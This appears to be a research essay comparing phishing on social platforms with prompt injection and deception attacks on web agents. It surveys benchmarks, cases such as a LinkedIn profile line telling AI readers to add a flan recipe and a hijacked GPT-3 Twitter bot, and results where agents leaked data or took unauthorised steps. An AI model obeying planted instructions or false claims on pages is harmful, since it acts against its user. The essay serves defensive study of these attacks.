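# Social platforms as a route for attacks on AI agents that read the web: a comparison with phishing

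## Phishing, prompt injection and agents that read the web

Phishing means tricking a person into giving up secrets or money, or into running harmful software, by posing as something trustworthy. It reaches people through email, text messages and social platforms, which are sites and apps such as Reddit, X, Facebook and LinkedIn where users post most of the content. Web agents now read these platforms too, and often see the same posts people do. A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing, sending or buying.

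Suppose an attacker posts a comment among the genuine replies in a forum thread about a printer that will not connect. The comment recommends and links to a repair page. A person with the same printer finds the thread, follows the link and types a password into a page that imitates the manufacturer's login. Another owner asks a web agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the same comment and may follow the link and fill in the same form. The comment may also contain an instruction written for AI agents, which the agent may carry out without following any link.

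The comment in this story is the lure, the content that draws a human or machine reader towards the harmful step. The payload is the part that does the harm, which is the fake login page for the person and malware in other cases. Fake login pages and malware can work on an agent too, but an agent's payload can also be plain text that it obeys, so a single comment can be both lure and payload.

### The agent's loop and the single stream of text

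A web agent works in a loop. It reads the page, chooses an action, carries the action out and reads the page that results, until it finishes the task or reaches a stopping condition. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, write the choice of action at step *t* as

*a*ₜ = Π(*s*ₜ, *T*, *B*, *H*ₜ)

Here Π is the agent with its underlying model, *s*ₜ is what the agent observes on the page (text, page structure, often a screenshot), *T* is the user's task, *B* is background information, which can include personal details, and *H*ₜ is the record of earlier observations and actions. Someone who can only post a comment controls just part of *s*ₜ. That is enough for an attack if the comment changes the agent's action, even though the user's task stays the same. Because *H*ₜ includes earlier observations, a comment that the agent read at step three can still influence it at step ten.

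The formula lists the four inputs separately, but the model receives them together. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's whole input as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The stream contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page and the model's own earlier reasoning, with role tags marking which is which. The model should treat text tagged as tool output, which includes web pages, as information and never as instructions. But according to *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, the agent has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data.

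Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from treating the field's contents as a command. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, why this fix isn't available for language models. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no separate operation for following instructions that an engineer could restrict to trusted text. He doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem completely.

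Early models learned to follow instructions but not to choose which ones to follow, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). Developers have responded by training agents on an instruction hierarchy, which places the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool's output. This helps, but as Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection*, "Ranking is a preference, not a partition." Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text reads than from its tag, and scored how strongly a model's internal state confused the two. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

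### Injection and deception

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which an AI system follows instructions planted in outside content that it was only meant to read. In a harmless example on LinkedIn, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. He then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a flan recipe, NDTV reported. The trick still worked in May 2026, when another LinkedIn user got recruiters' software to write in Old English, according to Tom's Hardware.

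Deceiving an agent means misleading it with false claims or a false setting, without telling it to drop its instructions. For example, a comment on a travel forum might wrongly say that a museum is closed on Mondays. An agent planning a trip might read the comment and book the visit for Tuesday, doing what its user asked but relying on false information.

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built test pages that work on agents "without any prompt injection or code exploitation". In one example, an agent filling in a survey submits the user's personal details when a pop-up asks it to verify the user's identity. They classify such cases by whether the page's story contradicts what the agent already knows or is merely something the agent can't check. They also consider whether the act the attacker wants contradicts the user's goal, oversteps it while seeming to fit,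 or matches it fully. If the story contradicts nothing the agent knows and the act matches the goal, they don't count the case as an attack. For example, a job application that needs an identity number is risky, but the risk is part of the task. The difficult cases are requests that overstep the goal, such as asking for a bank card number for a website membership, because they don't look like a change of task.

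A taxonomy from Google DeepMind makes much the same distinction. According to the technology news site The Decoder, "content injection traps" hide instructions where agents will read them, while "semantic manipulation traps" skew an agent's reasoning with emotional or authoritative-sounding content.

*LoginTrap* is a borderline case between prompt injection and deception. Guo and colleagues tested pages whose text made it look as if the agent had to log in to continue, and the login page belonged to the attacker. They class this as indirect prompt injection, since planted text steers the agent's actions. But the text leaves the user's task in place and gives the agent a false reason to log in along the way. A useful check is whether the act would serve the user if the planted claims were true. If the site really did require a login, logging in would be sensible, so the case leans towards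 deception. The flan recipe fails this check because it made no claim, only a request from someone with no right to make it. Some attacks are plainly both. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, gives the example of a report that falsely states that the user has approved an action and then instructs the agent to proceed.

The distinction between deception and prompt injection matters because an agent can resist one much better than the other. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled a user's money and private data by having a simulated con artist talk to them. It ran each task with deception alone, and again with planted instructions mixed into the conversation. On the Chinese-language tasks, adding instructions raised the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6 from 16.9% to 42.5% but lowered it against Anthropic's Opus 4.6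 from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because the blunt instructions alerted Opus to the con. A safety prompt reduced the older GPT-5.4's failure rate under deception alone from 18.1% to 0.6%, but even with that prompt the model failed in 45.0% of tasks when the attacker added instructions. *SEA* concludes that resistance to social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a target through false identities, misplaced trust and pressure, is a separate ability from resistance to injection.

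### Which of the two is closer to phishing

Deceiving an agent is closer to phishing than injecting instructions into it is. A person who falls for phishing is still pursuing their own goal, such as keeping an account open or claiming a refund, and the attacker succeeds by changing what they believe. A deceived agent goes wrong in the same way. Injection in its simplest form has no good human counterpart. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would comply, because even a gullible one can tell a customer from a manager when both speak English.

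OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering and compares it with phishing emails. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. It argues that phishing exploits inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw in the model, and that equating them shifts responsibility from the company that sells the agent to its users.

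The Decoder is right about the cause of the bare attack, but its argument is weaker for the attacks that OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes. Early injections could be simple commands added to a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore those, attackers began to wrap their instructions in a plausible story, and OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One 2025 email, reported to OpenAI by outside researchers, looked like routine office correspondence about a restructuring and worked in half of the company's tests. Such an attack requires the agent to believe a false account of the situation as well as take an order from the wrong source. David C's name for the underlying weakness, an "inherently confusable deputy", covers both. A confused deputy is a trusted party that an outsider tricks into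 using its authority on the outsider's behalf, and an employee who pays a forged invoice is also one.

### From Twitter bots to planted pages

Preamble, an AI security company, privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Rijo. On 11 September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation could make the model abandon the task. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Willison (2022) named the attack and traced it to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string.

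Three days later, Twitter users turned prompt injection on a working bot. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a GPT-3 bot that answered tweets with cheerful remarks about remote work. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022), users discovered that they could redirect the bot by replying to it. Hundreds joined in, the bot repeated ridiculous and embarrassing phrases, and it soon shut down. The attack caused only embarrassment because the bot could do nothing except tweet. There was also no third party to rob, since the people writing to the bot were the ones attacking it.

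Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could reach a model without direct contact, by placing instructions in material that the model would later retrieve for somebody else. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications that they built themselves. They listed social media posts among the places where an attacker could leave such instructions, and a Reddit comment has since misled Comet, the AI browser made by Perplexity. The victim of an indirect injection is a user who asked for something ordinary, and most people who meet a phishing post are likewise doing something ordinary. Greshake and colleagues also saw a further link with phishing, because a compromised chatbot could recommend a scam site to its user, who might trust a search engine's answer more than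 a suspicious email.

### Five stages, and what "carries over" means

An attack through a social platform, on a person or on an agent, passes through five stages.

| Stage | When the reader is a person | When the reader is a web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the content | The attacker posts, comments, sends a message or buys an advert | The attacker does the same |
| Spreading it | Shares, votes and ranking bring it to more people | Ranking and search bring it into the pages that agents open |
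| Meeting it | The person scrolls to it or opens it | The agent loads it while working on a task |
| Believing or obeying it | The person accepts a false claim | The agent acts on a false claim, or treats planted text as an instruction |
| The harmful act | The person types a password, pays or installs something | The agent types, sends, buys or installs something |

Here, an agent "believes" a claim if it acts as though the claim were true. The last stage depends heavily on whether the agent works in a logged-in session, where the user's accounts are open and the agent can act with the user's authority. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) uses "web agent" more broadly, to include chatbots that search the web and report back. These chatbots can pass through the first four stages as an agent does, but they have fewer ways to do harm at the fifth.

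*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack differently, into seven steps that run from initial access, when the injection reaches the AI system, to the attacker's final objective. This works for describing what malicious text does once inside, but it leaves out how the text is placed and spread, which a social platform controls. Boots borrows three phases from research on how people are deceived: orchestration, exploitation and execution. Orchestration covers everything up to the encounter, and splitting it into three is worthwhile because different parties can intervene. A forum's moderators can remove a comment, a search engine can rank it lower, and the maker of an agent can decide which sites the agent opens.

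The split also affects how to read test results. An attack has to get through every stage, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it got through the earlier ones. Guo and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both start their main tests with the agent on, or on its way to, a page the attacker controls. Their success rates therefore measure the belief and action stages, and give little information about how often an agent would come across such a page in ordinary use.

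Phishing "carries over" to agents at a given stage when the same cause exposes people and agents in the same way. For example, a forum that lets anyone comment exposes both to planted comments. A shared outcome is not enough. A person may install a fake update because a countdown clock hurried them, while an agent may install it because it mistook a stranger's comment for an instruction from its user. Both computers end up infected, but a warning to slow down would address only the person's mistake.

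"Cause" here means a feature of the platform or the content that the reader responds to, so it can be established without showing that an agent feels hurried or obliged. This requires a comparison in which only that feature changes. Boots ran one on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in two fictional office tasks. In both versions, the agent had agreed to give limited help, and another agent then asked it for something its user had not authorised. When the request also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to comply, the agent tried to take the unauthorised step in 96.7% of cases, compared with 43.3% when it did not. People are also more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. There is therefore some evidence of a common cause at the fourth stage for this one form of pressure, but it comes from a single small model, and Boots warns against assuming that a disguise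 that works on people will work on an AI system.

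## How phishing reaches people on social platforms

### Accounts and where they post

A phisher on a social platform needs an account to post from. A new one is easy to create because most platforms let anyone sign up, and it can carry any name and picture. In February and March 2023 the security company Group-IB found more than 3,200 Facebook profiles posing as support staff for Meta, which owns Facebook. According to Push Security's *Social media*, the scammers tagged the owners of business pages in public posts, warned that they would lose their accounts unless they verified them, and linked to copies of Facebook's login page.

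Phishers can also take over an account that already has friends and followers. The first detailed study of spam on Twitter, *@spam* (Grier and colleagues, 2010), suggested that most harmful links there came from hijacked accounts. It compared 25 million links tweeted in early 2010 with three blocklists, which are lists of web addresses known for spam, phishing or malware. The blocklists contained 8% of the links. About 95% of those led to what the researchers called scams, a category that included adverts for medicines, software and pornography, and only 5% led to phishing pages or malware. Most of the study's figures therefore describe spam in general.

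The researchers checked 43,000 accounts that had tweeted at least one of the links for signs of automation, such as posting at regular times or repeating the same text. Only 16% showed such signs. The others mostly posted ordinary tweets with a few harmful links among them, as one would expect if criminals had taken over real people's accounts. The researchers also entered a decoy account's login details into a widely advertised phishing site. The decoy account then began tweeting links to the same site and to other spam. The researchers searched for those links and found more than 20,000 other affected accounts.

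Some of the same researchers later studied 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended, and found that spammers had created most of them rather than hijacked them. The two studies got different results because they used different samples. Only 8% of the links from the suspended accounts ever appeared on a blocklist, so the earlier study would have missed most of them. Neither sample gives the true ratio of fake accounts to hijacked ones. In the later study, Twitter suspended 77% of the spam accounts within a day of their first tweet, and 89% had fewer than ten followers. About half reached people by mentioning their usernames, which sends them a notification, and 17% added the hashtags of popular topics. A hijacked account, by contrast, already has an audience. *Consequences of Connectivity* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2014) identified 14 million victims of hijacking on Twitter.

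Besides posts and replies, lures appear in direct messages, group chats, classified listings and adverts. North Korea's Lazarus Group used a fake job offer on LinkedIn to steal $540 million in cryptocurrency from the online game Axie Infinity, according to Push Security. Far more people fall for adverts. More than 40% of people who reported losing money to a social media scam in 2025 said they had ordered something they saw in an advert, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

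### How lures spread

On Twitter in 2010, the size of a lure's audience mattered much more than how often an account repeated it. Grier and colleagues had click counts from the link-shortening service bit.ly for 245,000 of the blocklisted links. Nearly 98% of these links had no clicks. The rest had more than 1.6 million clicks in total, 85% of them on the most-clicked tenth of those links. Among links with any clicks, the number of clicks correlated strongly with the number of accounts that tweeted the link and the number of followers who could see it (both coefficients were above 0.7), but only weakly with the number of times the link was tweeted (0.28).

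The researchers also estimated how often an exposure led to a click. If an account tweets a link *t* times to *f* followers, the link's reach is

reach = *t* × *f*

and the total reach is the sum over all the accounts that tweet it. A link tweeted three times to 1,000 followers has a reach of 3,000. On average, clicks came to 0.13% of reach, or about four clicks in this example. Earlier research on spam email had found rates of 0.003% to 0.006%. Both calculations start from messages sent, whether or not anyone looked at them, so part of the gap may only mean that people read more of their tweets than of their spam. Twitter also had little spam filtering at the time.

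Phishers used Twitter's lists of trending topics to reach people who didn't follow them. About 70% of tweets with links to phishing or malware contained a hashtag, compared with 22% of all tweets with links. More than 52,000 of the harmful tweets used the same hashtag, apparently to push it into the trending list.

Victims spread lures too. In the largest phishing campaign that Grier and colleagues described, websites offered people more Twitter followers in return for their passwords, then used their accounts to advertise the same websites. More than 21,000 accounts tweeted the links. People also pass on lures without losing control of their accounts. For *Understanding Susceptibility to Phishing in Mobile Instant Messaging Applications*, Ahmad (2026) surveyed 104 users of messaging apps and found that many forwarded links they had received, and were more likely to forward those from private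 groups than from public ones. The respondents were mostly young, educated men, and Ahmad recruited them through one another, so the survey is only a rough guide to users in general.

Scammers can buy adverts to reach people without having any followers. The FTC points out that they can use the same targeting tools as ordinary businesses to choose an audience by age, interests or shopping habits. The platform's own software may then narrow the audience further. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained, described in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them because Meta's system matches adverts to users' interests.

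### Trust borrowed from friends and crowds

The success of a phishing message depends heavily on who seems to have sent it. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) measured this at Indiana University in *Social Phishing*. They gathered lists of friends from public pages on social network sites and sent emails to students aged 18 to 24. One group received an email that seemed to come from a friend, while a control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. The link led to a page that asked for the student's university username and password, although its web address clearly didn't belong to the university. The researchers checked each password with the university's login service and didn't store it.

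| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Students who gave a valid login | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 | 72% (68–76%) |
| A stranger at the university | 94 | 15 | 16% (9–23%) |

Only the apparent sender differed between the groups, so the experiment isolates the effect of a friend's name, which made the attack succeed four and a half times as often. Even among science students, 77 of the 96 who heard from a "friend" gave up a password, compared with none of the 17 in the control group. Because of a programming error, 260 students received a message that was addressed to someone else and named the recipient as its original author, and 53% of them still entered their passwords.

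The 72% may be too high for students in general, because the researchers chose people who had published a lot about themselves. The lures were sent by email, so the experiment shows how useful information from social platforms is to a phisher, but gives only indirect evidence about lures posted on the platforms.

A deceptive message is harder to spot when an attacker sends it from a friend's hijacked account. In October 2024 someone took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to boast of profits from cryptocurrency. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, invested and lost C$40,000. He told Reuters that he thought he was talking to a trusted friend and had let his guard down. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline, although the recruiter estimated that Meta had received more than 100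 reports about it.

Phishing messages can also exploit people's trust in sources other than friends. In *Getting Users to Click*, Ahmad, Terzis and Renaud (2024) of the University of Strathclyde studied 67 phishing messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber. They used Google's image search to find pictures of messages that users and organisations had posted online between 2018 and 2022, and kept only messages in English that contained a link. Two people independently checked each message for six principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini.

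| Principle | How it works | Messages using it, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | People who are unsure do what others do | 51 |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like or resemble | 50 |
| Authority | People rarely question those in charge | 37 |
| Scarcity | People value what may run out | 23 |
| Reciprocity | People return favours | 11 |
| Commitment and consistency | People stick to what they have said or done before | 1 |

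Social proof was the most common persuasion principle in the messages, as it is in phone scams, whereas several earlier studies of phishing emails had found that authority or liking was the most common. About two thirds of the messages offered giveaways or rewards, and social proof was usually a claim that the sender had already received the prize. This claim is especially persuasive in a messaging app, where a friend may well have forwarded it. Most messages combined several principles, most often three.

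Social proof appeared in only one more message than liking, so the order of the top two could easily change in another sample. The collection also leaves out messages that nobody noticed or posted online, and it records what phishers try, which may differ from what works. Ahmad's thesis offers more direct evidence of what works, from an experiment that showed people invented messages with varied features. People's susceptibility differed significantly with their relationship to the sender, their habitual use of the app, and the presence of a link preview, the small panel with a title and picture that an app shows beneath a link.

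In the earlier survey, 75% of participants said they avoided links from unknown senders. They were more willing to click on links from friends, relatives and colleagues, but only 27% agreed that their contacts had the skills to protect them from phishing. Avoiding links from strangers does not protect people when a friend forwards a scam or loses control of an account.

### The click and the harmful act

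A phishing post usually harms people only if they act on it, most often by following a link to a page outside the platform. Of the 62 messages in the Strathclyde collection with links suitable for analysis, half used a web address that resembled the real organisation's. In almost half of all 67 messages, phishers had manipulated the link preview to show the organisation's name or logo. In Ahmad's survey, 46% of people said they looked at the preview to judge whether a link was safe.

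People who click tend to do so quickly. In *Social Phishing*, 70% of the successful logins came in the first 12 hours. On Twitter, 80% of the clicks on a sample of 20,000 spam links came within a day of the link's first appearance, and 90% came within two days. Grier and colleagues compared the time of each tweet with the date its link entered a blocklist, and found that blocklists were much too slow to prevent most of these clicks.

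| Blocklist | Tweets sent before the link was on the list | Average delay for those tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Google, phishing | 98% | 9 days |
| Google, malware | 92% | 25 days |
| URIBL, spam | 73% | 22 days |
| Joewein, spam | 97% | 4 days |

The figures understate how well Google's lists worked, because Twitter already blocked links on them and the study mostly included links that got through. But the other two lists, which Twitter didn't use, were also late. Even the four-day average delay was longer than the period in which most people clicked.

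A person who has typed a password into a fake page may do so again. After each successful login, Jagatic and colleagues showed the students a false message that the server was overloaded and asked them to try again later. Some students came back and entered their passwords more than 80 times.

Investment scams take longer. According to the FTC, victims often join WhatsApp groups where supposedly successful investors share invented testimonials, and then open an account on a fake trading site. The site shows false profits and may let victims withdraw a small amount, which persuades them to put in more. In both investment and romance scams, much of the persuasion takes place in conversation, and the scammer gets nothing until the victim chooses to act, for example by making a bank transfer.

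### Losses and income from scam adverts

People in the United States reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to the FTC. The figure was $261 million in 2020 and has risen every year since. Nearly 30% of people who reported losing money to any scam said it started on social media. Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of the losses, although shopping scams produced more reports. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) breaks the losses down by platform. Scams that began on Facebook cost people $794 million, more than those that began by text message ($639 million) or email ($569 million). Scams that began on Meta's other platforms, WhatsApp and Instagram, cost a further $425 million and $234 million.

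These totals cover more than phishing, since they include sexual blackmail and shops that sent counterfeit goods. They also leave out most victims. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Part of the rise since 2020 could come from a larger share of victims filing reports.

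Platforms earn money from some of these scams. In late 2024 Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, according to documents that Reuters obtained. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion adverts with clear signs of fraud every day. It banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other suspected scammers higher prices to deter them, which also earned Meta more from each advert they still placed.

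Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that tests of the higher prices had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

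Meta's experience in China suggests that enforcement can greatly reduce revenue from ads for scams and other banned content. A special team cut their share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the company had always intended the team to be temporary.

Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that it had profited from scam adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On 3 December the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to deal properly with such adverts. Some of the adverts showed AI-generated public figures who claimed to have made money from bogus investments, and led to fake sites that asked for payment details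 (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said that it had removed 159 million scam adverts and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year (ABC News, 2026, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*). These figures don't measure how many scam adverts people still see.

### Five features to check against agents

Social platforms help phishers because anyone can post, posts can reach many people, and attackers can exploit existing trust and target particular people. Having to get someone to click a link limits phishers somewhat, because that person may notice a strange address or reconsider. Platforms can also check a link before it opens, and anti-phishing courses can teach people to pause before clicking. These protections may be weaker for AI agents, because an attack on an agent can be plain text, with no link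 to click.

| Feature | What it means for phishing | What to check for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Open posting | Anyone can place a lure among genuine posts at little cost | Whether agents read and use posts by unknown accounts |
| Reach | Followers, popular topics and adverts bring one lure to many people | Whether search and ranking bring planted posts into the pages that agents open |
| Borrowed trust | A friend's name, a familiar brand or an approving crowd makes a false claim believable | Whether an agent complies more often when only the apparent source or the signs of approval change |
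| Targeting | Public profiles and advertising tools help the phisher choose victims and suit the lure to them | Whether an attacker can aim a post at agents doing a particular task or working for a particular user |
| Need for a click | The person must follow a link, pay or reply before any harm occurs | Whether an agent must open a link, or can come to harm from text on the page it is already reading |

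## How AI agents come to read social posts

### Three routes to a post

In the shortest route, a user with a forum thread open asks the browser's assistant for a summary. The browser then passes the assistant the thread, including comments the user hasn't scrolled to.

Agents also reach social posts by searching. When a user asks for a good restaurant or a way to fix a printer, the agent queries a search engine and opens some of the results, which may include forum threads. The user didn't choose the forum and may not know the agent read it. Deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a report with citations, can open far more pages this way than most people would.

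Other agents watch a feed or the replies to an account, as the Remoteli.io bot did. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to post daily updates about AI research on LinkedIn. An agent with a recurring task like this returns to the platform every day without a new request. If it also reads replies and mentions, an attacker can contact it directly instead of relying on a search engine to lead the agent to a post.

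### How often AI tools use social platforms

AI search tools cite the web pages they use to answer questions, so outsiders can count how often the tools cite each site. *We Analyzed 248K Reddit Posts* (Loktionova, 2025), a study for the marketing software company Semrush, examined answers to 217,000 prompts. *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (Axios, 2026) used figures from Promptwatch, which tracks citations for brands. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) recorded the pages that three open-source research agents retrieved for 176 questions on subjects such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants.

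| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loktionova | Answers with a link to Reddit, October 2025 | ChatGPT Search 12.6%, Google AI Mode 9%, Perplexity 3.5% |
| Axios | ChatGPT Search citations that point to Reddit, summer 2026 | 3.83% up to 7 August, 0.52% from 14 August |
| Huang and colleagues | Citations that point to social platforms | Google AI Overviews 8.5%, an OpenAI model with web search 0.1% |
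| Zhang and colleagues | Retrieved pages that consist of user-generated content | 17–23% |

The rows measure different things, since one answer can have many citations and an agent retrieves pages it never cites. Zhang and colleagues also count Wikipedia as user-generated, so Reddit and similar sites make up only part of their figure. The 0.1% figure comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that was answering mostly factual questions and often cited Wikipedia for them. Questions about products or personal problems would probably lead to forums more often.

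The shares also change quickly. Reddit's share of citations across seven AI tools grew by at least 73% between October 2025 and January 2026, according to figures from the marketing agency Tinuiti in Search Engine Land. In August, Reddit's citations fell by 86% in ChatGPT, 31% in Google's AI Mode and 11% in its AI Overviews, though Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data. ChatGPT still used Reddit. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a search in which ChatGPT picked out a single subreddit, one of Reddit's topic forums, looked back ten years and took six of its eight citations from there. By November, Google's AI was citing social media 52% more and ChatGPT 44% less, according to a Semrush study described in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026). YouTube led in AI Overviews, Reddit led in ChatGPT, and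 TikTok gained in all four tools that Semrush followed.

AI search tools cite other social platforms besides Reddit. Peec AI's *Most cited domains in AI search* ranks the sites behind 30 million citations in March 2026, with Reddit first, YouTube second, LinkedIn third and Facebook eighth. LinkedIn appeared in 11% of AI answers in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn ranks 2 in AI citations*, although LinkedIn helped produce that study.

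Citation counts probably understate how much social content these systems read. *Elevator Talk*, a summary by the marketing agency 97th Floor of data from the company DEJAN, reports that Reddit was among the candidate sources in 76% of OpenAI's searches but had a citation rate of only 0.61%. For Anthropic, it reports no Reddit pages among nearly 140,000 sources. These figures are second-hand, and a candidate source may be only a title and a short extract. But if they are roughly right, ChatGPT could cite Reddit much less without reading it any less. This matters for attacks because a planted instruction can affect an agent that reads a page without citing it.

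### Crawling bans and login walls

Reddit began to shut out unlicensed bots in 2024. It announced changes to its robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) which pages not to fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, and Engadget's *Reddit puts AI scrapers on notice* mentions reports that Perplexity and other AI companies regularly did. Reddit therefore also blocked or slowed down bots whose owners had no agreement with it. By late June the file barred every crawler, and Google was the only search engine that still worked on Reddit, according to Willison's *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now* (2024). Google and OpenAI both made licensing deals with Reddit that year, so how much of Reddit an agent can find depends partly on whose search engine it uses.

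In July 2026 Reddit put its older page design behind a login, saying that logged-out use of the design was "a significant source of abusive scraping and automated traffic" (Cole K, 2026, *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*). In October it announced that the whole site would mostly require a login, partly to stop bots from copying its data. The change could affect most of its audience, since 59% of its daily visitors in the third quarter were logged out (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*). Reddit planned to start with tests outside the United States. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*).

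This exception leaves the search route largely open, although Reddit may still block an agent it recognises as a bot. The login wall does more to stop anonymous agents from browsing between threads. It doesn't stop attackers, because they already needed an account to post comments.

Login walls also affect some kinds of agent much more than others. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents by where they run. An agent installed as a browser extension works inside the user's own browser, with the user's accounts open, so it can read whatever the user can. Others start a fresh browser on the user's computer or run on a remote machine, and a login wall stops them until someone logs in. The wall therefore keeps out agents that could do little with the user's accounts, but lets in those that could do the most damage if a post misled them. Reddit could still catch some of these by their behaviour.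 In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a Reddit spokesperson said the company would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human was behind them.

### What the model receives

An agent's model may receive a page in a different form from the one a person sees in a browser. Some agents get only the short extract that a search engine shows beneath each result. Others use a text extractor, which keeps only the page's words, or read the page structure, which is the browser's internal list of headings, buttons, links and text. Agents can also work from a screenshot, sometimes with software that recognises the text in it, and many combine a screenshot with the page structure. Shapira and colleagues point out that this combination helps an agent understand a page but also gives an attacker more ways to attack it.

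Extracted text can include words that no person would see. A browser applies styling rules that set the colour, size and visibility of each piece of text, but an extractor usually keeps the words and discards the rules. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to human visitors. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary text. Saxton's agents answered the question about bins, reported the instructions as untrusted and did not follow them. The test covered only one page and one home-built system, so it is better evidence of what enters a model than of how models respond.

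Someone who posts a comment has fewer ways to hide text than someone who owns the whole page, because the platform controls the styling. But platforms have features that hide text, such as spoiler tags, which cover a passage until the reader clicks on it. An attacker may not even need to hide text, because few people read the two hundredth comment in a thread, while an agent may receive all two hundred at once. If the agent's maker limits how much text goes to the model, however, the agent may receive only the first part of the thread.

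Screenshots are closer to what a person sees, but text recognition can still pick up writing too faint for people to notice. The format in which an agent receives a page also affects how often it follows instructions there.

### Search ranking in place of likes

People see lures in their feeds, where likes, shares and follower counts help them spread. Most agents don't scroll through a feed, so a post reaches them mainly if a search returns it and its text is relevant to the task. Popularity seems to matter little. In Loktionova's data, 80% of the Reddit posts that AI tools cited had fewer than 20 upvotes, and the median was between 5 and 8, depending on the tool. An unpopular post can therefore reach AI tools, but votes may still have an effect, since the data cover only cited posts and most Reddit posts may get few votes anyway.

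Votes may matter more once a tool has found a thread. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, the platform's AI search, 10,000 questions three times each. Within a thread, it strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and those that replied directly to the original post. It was also more likely to use formal and directive comments than accounts of personal experience. Phishing messages in chat apps often rely on such accounts, so a style that persuades people may be less likely to reach the model.

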